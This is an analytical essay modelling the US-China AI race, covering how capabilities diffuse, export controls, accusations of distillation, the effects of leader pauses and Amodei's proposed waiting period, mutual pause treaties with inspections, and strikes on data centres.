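The access effect can be large. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on the image collection ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or almost fourfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the same result 21 months later without a larger budget. By then, the leader would have something better because of the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread while the largest investors keep discovering new ones first, unless performance reaches a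 ceiling. Their curves are conceptual, so the model doesn't predict how many months the spread takes.

A later paper puts numbers on the curve and reaches a more optimistic conclusion for the follower. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a published scaling law for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

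Here C is effective training compute, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can get below. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less.

They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. If the two start level, the gap in loss after t years is proportional to

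(hs)^(−αt) − (hsm)^(−αt),

where h, s and m are the yearly multiples for hardware, algorithms and spending, and α is 0.155. The gap grows at first, because the leader has more compute, then shrinks as both approach the floor. It peaks after

(1/(α ln m)) · ln[ln(hsm)/ln(hs)] years,

which is 3.3 years with these values. An older scaling law with a smaller α moves the peak to nine or ten years. The paper's data from real models are mixed. The gap in a knowledge test between the best models and cheap ones narrowed, but a comparison by number of parameters suggested a constant or growing gap.

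In a race to a fixed target, a lead can grow when measured in time while it shrinks when measured in loss. The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's fourteenfold. After ten years the meek developer is almost five years behind and falling further back, although the difference in loss has become small. If the follower instead always spends a tenth as much as the leader, the lag stays at twelve months while the gap in loss shrinks by about 30% a year. Diminishing returns can therefore explain why Chinese models feel nearly as good as American ones, but not why China trails by six months instead of 25.

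Whether the lag or the gap in quality matters more depends on the task. A slightly worse translation is fine for most users, but a slightly weaker system may lose nearly every time in trading or in a contest between attackers and defenders. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and calculate that a leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with many steps that must all be right. They are unsure whether their result holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on AI-generated data, since those models can go beyond imitating human text. Developers now train most frontier models this way.

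### Export controls as a change in the growth rate

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In the basic model, a lasting restriction lowers the follower's growth rate, gF, while the leader's, gL, stays the same. With shared algorithms, the lag then lengthens each year by

(gL − gF) / (gL + a) years.

If American compute triples each year and Chinese compute doubles, the lag grows by only two months a year. Without shared algorithms, it would grow by almost four and a half months a year. Export controls therefore act slowly, and the spread of algorithms roughly halves their effect. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives another reason why good Chinese models aren't evidence that controls have failed, which is that stopping a single training run is harder than holding back a whole industry. A company that is short of chips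 can still gather enough to train one impressive model, but this leaves it fewer chips for running experiments and serving customers.

Chinese companies have also got around the controls, for example by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, since American law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

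Rented chips make up nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress estimates in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Losing all the rented chips would multiply China's compute by a step factor of about 0.75, which would eventually add a month and a half to the lag if the two sides share algorithms. The loss would add a little over two months if ChinaTalk's higher count of rented chips is right.

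The rule will affect some labs much more than these averages imply. Tencent has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, but it has a stockpile of Nvidia chips, as do Alibaba and ByteDance. Smaller labs have neither stockpiles nor other profitable businesses to pay for a delay. Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Going from a release every six months to one every twelve would raise the average age of Moonshot's best model from three months to six, which would add three months to its average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before.

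Chinese labs may find new ways to get computing power. Middlemen could lease it in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and many Nvidia H200 chips are reportedly in Hong Kong. The United States has approved the H200 for sale to China, but Beijing has effectively blocked imports to help its own chipmakers.

If Beijing relented, large sales could undo years of controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. One H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the shipment would double China's total compute, as estimated by ChinaTalk, and shorten the lag by up to 3.7 months.

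### The accusations of distillation

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, which Anthropic's terms of service restrict. It alleged that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these exchanges might amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

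China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot over distillation and restricted chips entirely unfounded. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and American labs openly use it on their own models. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a lab has permission to distill a model and partly about how much distillation helps.

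Outsiders have little direct evidence on either point. Some analysts compare the words that different models overuse, and their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from using OpenAI's outputs to using those of Google's Gemini. But such resemblances are hard to interpret, because text written by AI is now all over the internet.

Efforts to block distillation are now providing a better test of its effect on the lag. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and labs increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if these defences work. If distillation accounts for half of a thirteen-month lead, the lag should eventually grow by more than this estimate implies. The new chip rule will make the result harder to interpret because it started at almost the same time.

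### How long a lead Washington could secure

Anthropic's essay argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it competes with Chinese labs for customers, says it is a victim of the distillation it describes, and would gain from the measures it recommends.

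The essay's range is nevertheless close to the basic model's results for a tenfold compute ratio, which are 12 months if China can still copy algorithms and 25 months if it can copy nothing. The upper end would be hard to reach with the essay's measures, which would restrict chips and access to models but wouldn't stop researchers from reading papers or changing jobs. If algorithms were still shared, a 24-month lead would require about 110 times China's compute. The essay also predicts a continuing contest with no finishing line.

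Chinese executives disagree about where the gap is heading, and sometimes the same executive has given conflicting views. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, said early in 2026 that the gap might be widening. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

### Does compute decide the race?

The AI Futures Project argued that "it all comes down to compute". It predicted that China would trail by three to six months through 2028, even with a fifth of America's compute, because China would concentrate its chips in one national project while American compute stayed divided. The forecast has held up well, but not for that reason. In November 2026 the lag was already close to the predicted range, although Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still separate companies. Diffusion seems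 to have kept the lag short instead.

The project also argues that China can't make up the difference with more researchers. In its forecast of how fast AI could improve itself, multiplying top-level research talent by a thousand speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers". But if progress rises with a constant power of talent, the same forecast implies that this advantage would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, which would help in a close race. That is still much less than a tenfold advantage in chips, and nobody has shown that China has such a lead in talent.

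Critics have objected more strongly to the project's treatment of Chinese hardware. In an online discussion of a Huawei paper, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one complained that the *AI 2027* compute forecast basically ignores China as a producer of chips. CloudMatrix links 384 Huawei chips into one system that rivals Nvidia's best. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that Huawei's strategy makes sense only at the level of whole systems, where fast networks and large pools of memory make up for weaker chips. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

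Good systems get more out of China's chips without increasing the supply. The reply to the critic was that CloudMatrix costs about twice as much as American hardware for the same work, while American companies invest four to five times as much. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. The tightest limit at present is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of it in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's software is also less reliable, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

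The two sides disagree less about the 2030s. The same reply gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, in both compute and models. By then China may be able to make the most advanced chips without foreign equipment, and the United States may be running short of electricity, which China has in abundance. The AI Futures Project expects China to produce chips in large numbers in the early 2030s if export controls stay loose, and in the late 2030s if Washington enforces them firmly.

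Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China at the end of 2030, and from then on Chinese compute triples each year while a power shortage limits American compute to doubling. The two countries would have equal compute after 5.7 years, in 2036. China's present position is therefore much stronger if the target is distant than if some lab reaches it before 2030.

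## A leader that pauses or slows down

A leader can also give up part of its lead on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay gives Anthropic time to tighten its security and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

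Whether a leader can delay like this and keep its lead depends on what happens to its chips in the meantime and how much its rivals rely on its work.

### How long the leader can stop

If the leader also stops adding chips during the pause, its timetable moves back by the length of the pause. It keeps its lead only if the pause is shorter than the calendar lag, ln(r)/g. For example, if the leader has twice the follower's compute and compute doubles every six months, the leader can pause for up to six months before it loses its lead.

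Most pauses under discussion would stop training but not construction. Suppose the leader stops working towards the target for P years and keeps buying chips, which it uses for customers or safety research until it restarts. At a time t after the restart, it has completed

(C/g) · r · (1 + e^(gt) − e^(gP))

operations, where C is the follower's compute at the start of the pause. This is the total it would have reached without stopping, minus the work it missed. The follower has completed (C/g) · e^(gt). If the follower reaches the target D years after the pause began, the leader gets there first only if its own total is larger at that moment. The longest safe pause is therefore

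(1/g) · ln[1 + (1 − 1/r) · e^(gD)].

With r = 2 and a six-month doubling time, the results are as follows.

| Follower reaches the target after | Longest safe pause, chip growth stops | Longest safe pause, chips accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 19 months |
| 36 months | 6 months | 30 months |

The pauses in the last column can be so long because a growing project does most of its work near the end. In the twelve-month case, the leader restarts after nine and a half months with three times as many chips as when it stopped, and does all its remaining work in the last two and a half months.

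But the follower has the larger compute total from month six until the finish. If the leader has to stay ahead throughout, it can pause for only six months, however many chips it buys. It also has to guess D, the time the follower needs to finish. A leader that expects the follower to need two years, and so pauses for nineteen months, loses if the follower needs only one year.

The same arithmetic gives the cost of Anthropic's delay. A project that would otherwise have finished after t years loses

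(1/g) · ln[1 + (e^(gP) − 1) · e^(−gt)]

years by pausing for P. If compute triples yearly, a complete six-week halt costs Anthropic two weeks when the target is a year away and five days when it is two years away. The real cost in operations should be smaller, since Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. If each model has to be finished before work on the next can begin, however, the whole six weeks carries through to the end.

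A leader with r times the follower's compute can slow down without ever falling behind if it keeps at least 1/r of its own compute working towards the target, because it then does at least as much work each day as the follower. At the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep 68% of its compute working towards the target to stay ahead of Anthropic. A country with ten times its rival's compute would need to keep only 10%.

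### A follower that learns from the leader

These formulas assume that the follower works alone. But much of Chinese labs' progress comes from American work, and they would lose some of that source if the American labs stopped. The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this effect in its model.

In Gan's model, installed compute K doubles every six months. Capability F runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability grows at the rate

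dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε,

where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, φ(F) is the productivity of research with a model of capability F, and ε measures how much extra compute helps. Gan sets ε to one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Research at F = 1 is ten times as productive as at F = 0, because AI systems do more of the work. At full speed, with half its compute on capability research, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months and covers the second half of the distance in the last three.

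The follower's capability, F_B, grows at the rate

dF_B/dt = own research + δ · (F − F_B).

The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. It falls to zero when the follower catches up, because nothing is left to copy.

### Why a six-month lag can take twelve months to close

Suppose the leader stops, and the follower's own research adds a constant amount a to its capability each month. The gap G = F − F_B then shrinks according to

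dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Solving this from an initial gap G₀ gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting G(t) to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time, with G now standing for the gap when the leader stops:

(1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a).

While the leader was still moving, a follower keeping pace advanced at a speed of a + δG, so its lag was G/(a + δG) months. If u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, the catch-up time is (1 + u) · ln(1 + u)/u times the lag. With almost no diffusion, the catch-up time and the lag are nearly equal. With more diffusion, catching up takes longer than the lag.

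For the catch-up time to be twice the lag, as with a twelve-month catch-up and a six-month lag, u must be about 3.9. The follower then closes nearly 16% of the original gap in the first month after the leader stops, but under 4% in the twelfth. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

The lag and catch-up time in this example are untested judgements. Gan took them from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, these inputs imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. The simple formula gives 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month one, so the percentage depends heavily on these two judgements.

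### How slowly a leader can go

If the leader moves at a steady speed v instead of stopping, the gap tends towards

(v − a)/δ.

If the leader's speed v is at least the follower's own research speed a, this value stays at zero or above and the follower never passes. If v is below a, the follower eventually passes unless the leader reaches the finish first. Even when v is above a, the lead shrinks if v is less than a + δG, and the catch-up time shrinks with it.

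In Gan's calibration, a leader at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research, but it needs only 0.86% to stay above the threshold. If the leader puts 0.5% into capability research and 25% into safety, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

The floor is this low because the follower is very weak. At the same capability and date, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which in this model takes only 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has much more compute than that. If it had a tenth of America's compute and spent the same share of it on research, its own research would run at 32% of the American pace. The American floor would then be 5% of compute, a tenth of the full-speed share, as the basic model's 1/r rule also implies.

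Gan tested stronger followers that advance through their own research instead of diffusion, and kept the lag at six months. The first column below shows their research speed converted into compute. The last column shows the latest month at which an agreement between the two countries to pause still holds.

| Follower's research compute, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if the leader stops now | Last month of a workable agreement |
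|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| about 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| about 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 100% | none | 4.4 months | never |

China has between a sixteenth and a fifth of America's compute, which puts it roughly between the second and third rows of the table. On these numbers, the United States could stop for about eight months, not twelve, before China caught up.

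A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by restricting the follower's access to chips, which slows the follower's own research, or by guarding its methods, which slows diffusion. With a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either the follower's research speed or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. In the full model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

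### A mutual pause with a time limit

If both countries pause AI development, the gap between them stays fixed, and they can continue safety research without either falling behind. But if their chips keep accumulating, a country that secretly resumes development later will have more compute.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time if it cheats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
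| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

When compute doubles every six months and ε is one half, the follower's own research speed doubles each year. In the simple formula for catch-up time, (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a), doubling a then cuts the time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts it to 5.1. The full model's figures are slightly higher.

An inspection system that is fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow. If the follower starts cheating in month twelve and inspectors discover it ten months later, the follower will have been ahead for over a month.

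More frequent inspection would help, but it costs money. In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that its rival fails to answer at 3.2. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, because

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

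If inspectors make m discoveries per month on average, the chance that they find a breach within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 0.0556. Together these conditions require w, the catch-up time, to be at least 6.89 months. In the first table's case with the weakest follower, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter a breach would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

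The time limit for an agreement is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The limit is month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme, and also if compute doubles every three months. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research makes cooperation safer and more valuable, which moves the limit to month 25.5.

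Gan presents all of these as scenario inputs. The payoffs depend on values for survival and control that are not based on evidence, and the countries in the example are willing to accept a lot of risk. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost 5.2 compared with a gain of 1.5.

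A higher risk of catastrophe can also weaken the agreement. Gan's underlying scenario puts the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race between the two countries at 80%. If governments believed that figure, a country that caught its rival cheating might prefer to stay paused, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. On those assumptions, safety research during the pause makes the threat credible by month 6.1, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

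A follower that cheats during a pause can take the lead and still finish second. Suppose it cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end before restarting. Once the follower passes the point where the leader stopped, it no longer benefits from diffusion and has to rely on its own weak research. The leader restarts with eight times the research capacity it had at the beginning and still finishes first, in month 39.6. The 18.9-month limit therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it to disable the other's programme.

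### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The essay instead recommends legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. After training a much more capable frontier model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. According to Mynavi News, the responsible agency could extend the wait.

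Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to prevent a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

During the waiting period, researchers can keep using the previous model, so the rule slows the leader without stopping it. How much it slows the leader depends on how much better the new model is than the old one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI-driven research and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new frontier model, but it is still small because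 the model already in use is only slightly behind.

This is much less time than Amodei hoped to gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the relation between wait and delay stays roughly linear, a one-year delay would require waiting about six months after each model.

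The small effect is an advantage in the race with China. If China's progress didn't slow at all, a delay of 126 days, or about four months, would shrink a lead of six and a half months to less than two and a half. At the same rate, a 90-day wait would delay progress by about six months and use up nearly the whole lead. Both figures overstate the loss, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American methods and models to copy while American progress was slower. The American labs would also still move much faster than the speed at which China could pass them. Adding four months to an 18-month sprint would slow them to about four fifths of full speed on average, while China's own research could sustain about a third of full speed.

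Staying ahead doesn't necessarily make the world safer. Gan tested a similar rule, under which the leader's researchers always use a model from a fixed number of months earlier. Considering the leader alone, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But when the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the chance that either country causes a catastrophe from 80% to 87%. The leader stays ahead but loses time late in the process, when the systems are most dangerous, and the follower gets close while taking fewer precautions.

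In the same scenario, a twelve-month pause by the leader at the start, spent on safety research, cuts the global figure from 80% to 29%, which favours pausing early. These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower completes its programme anyway, the figure after such a pause is 94%.

Amodei would combine the slowdown with other measures to counter the Chinese threat. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. In Gan's equation, the chip measures would reduce the follower's own research, and the others would reduce diffusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the American lead is larger than Amodei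 says, especially if China has to push the frontier forward alone. The overtaking threshold supports that argument, since a follower that relies on copying slows down as it draws level.

Other critics think the measures are too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that level by no more than twelve weeks, even if research stopped completely during each wait.

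Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company was complying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the new run begin. Safety and security research is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside the labs with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Mowshowitz reports that the labs are giving evaluators less access than promised.

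Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June. Anthropic delayed the model's release, not its research, so this is better evidence about the commercial lead than about who would reach a distant target first. But a lab that follows even the 14-day rule alone would lose about five weeks by Gould and Bostock's estimate, and the gap between the best American labs is often not much longer. A law that applied the wait to every American lab would leave their order roughly unchanged.

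### Plan A

*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario from AI Futures Project, is the most detailed proposal for a mutual pause. The group calls the policy in it "Plan A" because it is what they recommend, not what they predict. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They let AI advance under joint control until it matches the best human experts in 2035, then halt further advances until 2040.

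Under the slowdown, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and both sides can see the other's research. Life still changes quickly. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

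A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow a thousandfold during the pause, and the follower's catch-up time would fall to about one month by the end. At the chip industry's recent pace of about 2.5-fold a year, that growth would take seven and a half years. At this slower pace, the simple formula gives a limit of roughly 25 months for a workable agreement and a catch-up time of two and a half months after five years. Plan A also freezes AI at a later stage than Gan's example, when AI speeds up research more, so a secret project might move even faster.

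In the equation, the catch-up time falls only because compute grows, so a treaty that also capped the number of chips would keep it at its starting value. The cap would be a large sacrifice, since the same chips serve customers and run the economy.

Gan also assumes that a country that cheats can restart its whole national programme in secret. Under Plan A's inspections, it could use only the chips it had hidden. In the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has some 200 million, about half of them used for AI research. With 0.5% of the research compute, the project's own research would run at about 7% of the normal pace, roughly half that of Gan's follower. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about sixteen months, which would shrink only if the project obtained more chips. How long Plan A could last therefore depends mainly on whether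 inspectors can find hidden chips. In the scenario, they have better tools for this by 2040, including reliable lie detectors.

Plan A's openness creates a different problem. If both countries can read each other's research, the follower may catch up to the permitted limit while the leader waits there. Whichever side then breaks the agreement immediately moves ahead. In Gan's example of two equal countries, an agreement is possible until month 12.4 if a lead must be twelve months to be decisive, but no agreement is possible if six months is enough. If a treaty collapsed after several years, many developers could be ready to build superintelligence, where there had been only a few before.

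*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a similar treaty, acknowledges that its plan would give up America's technological lead and that inspections could expose sensitive information. It argues that racing to superintelligence would be more dangerous. Someone who thinks that danger is small has little reason to accept such a treaty, and Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have dismissed Plan A on those grounds.

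Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would speed up a response once someone had noticed a breach, but Plan A also needs inspectors inside both countries' data centres to notice breaches in time.

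## When data centres are destroyed or disabled

A leader that pauses can restart because it keeps its chips, but war, fire or a long power failure can take them away for good. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it struck nearby. A second cluster of data centres in Bahrain failed in April, which took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. By mid-September AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE, and for Bahrain it had promised only a further update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*).

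These sites ran ordinary cloud services, so losing them had little effect on the AI race. But the damage gives some idea of how long repairs take and what survives.

### A single loss

Suppose the leader's compute falls overnight to a fraction k of its former level, then grows at the same rate g as before. Let C be the follower's compute on that day, and rC the leader's just before the loss. After t years the leader has completed

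(C/g) · r · (1 − k + k·e^(gt))

operations, and the follower (C/g) · e^(gt). If r·k is at least 1, the leader still has at least as many chips as the follower and wins however distant the target is.

If r·k is below 1, the follower now has more chips and will eventually overtake. The leader wins only if, without the loss, it would have finished within

(1/g) · ln[(1 − k)/(1 − rk)] years.

If a leader with twice the follower's compute loses three quarters of it (r = 2, k = 0.25) and compute doubles every six months, the formula shows that the leader still wins if it was less than 3.5 months from the target. A leader that was three months away now takes 8.5 months but wins by about two weeks, because it had already done most of the computation. If it was six months away, it takes nearly fourteen months, and the follower wins by two months.

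The leader faces the same deadline whether its own compute is cut fourfold or the follower's grows fourfold. If OpenAI had lost half its compute at the end of 2025, it would have beaten Anthropic only if it was less than 6.8 months from the target. The same limit would have applied if Anthropic had doubled its compute instead.

### Whether finished work survives

The formula assumes that the leader keeps everything it has already computed, including its models' weights, its data and the results of its experiments. This is reasonable for weights. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a developer can easily keep copies in several places.

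But AWS could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers in Bahrain had moved out in time because AWS advised them to leave after the first site failed in March. A lab that lost all its sites at once would have no such warning.

If the leader in the example also loses a fifth of its past operations, it must be within 25 days of the target to win, instead of within 3.5 months. If it loses more than half of them, it is behind from the first day.

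### When new chips keep arriving

The formula also assumes that a smaller fleet grows by proportionally fewer chips. A developer that loses three quarters of its fleet would then receive only a quarter of the new chips it had expected. That could happen if the loss destroyed its revenue or frightened its lenders. If the developer has already ordered the chips and has somewhere to put them, though, they arrive on the old schedule, and only the chips it has lost are missing. The leader's total after t years is then

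(C/g) · r · [e^(gt) − (1 − k)·gt].

The table compares the two cases for the same example, in months from the loss.

| Leader's finish without the loss | Follower's finish | Leader's finish if new deliveries shrink too | Leader's finish if new chips arrive on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 18 | 22.2 | 14.3 |
| 24 | 30 | 35.6 | 25.1 |

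With deliveries on schedule, the leader wins in every row. The longest delay a single loss can cause is

(1/g) · ln[e/(e − 1 + k)] years,

which is 2.8 months here, less than half the leader's six-month lead. Even a leader that lost every chip it had would stay ahead if it started with more than 1.58 times the follower's compute. When compute triples each year, losing the entire fleet costs at most five months, because the missing chips soon become a small fraction of the new ones.

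Real losses would fall between the two cases. Chips need buildings and power, and an attack destroys those too. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and xAI got Colossus 1 running in a little over four months. AWS's repairs in the UAE had already taken more than six months.

### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

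A far more detailed published model of military strikes on AI compute leads to a similar conclusion. It calculates how much later a country that lost some of its chips would reach the effective compute needed to train either an AI that outperforms human AI researchers or a superintelligence.

The model uses Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* for world compute and Epoch AI's data on computing clusters to divide each country's chips among sites. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, based on ChinaTalk's estimates. Its share falls to 9% by the date of the strikes because the model assumes that the United States will partly cut off China's access to chips through imports, smuggling and rentals abroad. A country that loses chips in the model also loses some algorithmic progress.

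A single strike that removes 50–90% of a country's present compute has very little effect on its timeline. Each year's new chips outnumber the previous year's, so growth soon makes up for most of the loss. Damage to chip production causes a peak delay almost ten times as long. This effect fades as the target approaches, because by then the developer has already installed most of the chips it needs. Losing both compute and chip production adds little to the peak delay but keeps the delay long until a later date.

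In the basic model, the delay caused by lost production rises steeply with a project's distance from its target. If compute was tripling yearly and all growth stops, a project six months from the target is delayed by only two months. A project one year away is delayed by ten months, and one two years away by more than five years unless production recovers.

In the model, extensive attacks delay the United States or China by roughly one to five years. No scenario delays superintelligence by more than three years if the attack comes in the last year of development. These results assume that the country under attack keeps building at full speed. But private investors would hesitate to pay for new data centres that might also be destroyed, so the government would have to pay for them or accept a longer delay.

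A government could also give the surviving chips to one lab. In the model, the leading company receives 90% of them and uses them all for research, which nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and production. After an attack on production alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had otherwise.

This is less surprising given the figures for late 2025. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI used perhaps 870,000 for research. If nine tenths of the American chips had disappeared and OpenAI had received 90% of the rest, its research compute would have risen to about 1.3 million. OpenAI's progress would have increased by less than its compute, because many of those chips would have been in small clusters or of incompatible types, and every other lab's work would have stopped.

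### Repeated losses

A single loss leaves the growth rate unchanged, but repeated losses lower it. If compute falls to a fraction k every τ years and grows from what is left, its average growth rate drops from g to

g − ln(1/k)/τ.

A leader with ten times its rival's compute would still have five times as much after losing half of it once. If it loses half every year while its rival loses nothing, the fourth loss puts it behind, and a larger initial lead would only delay this.

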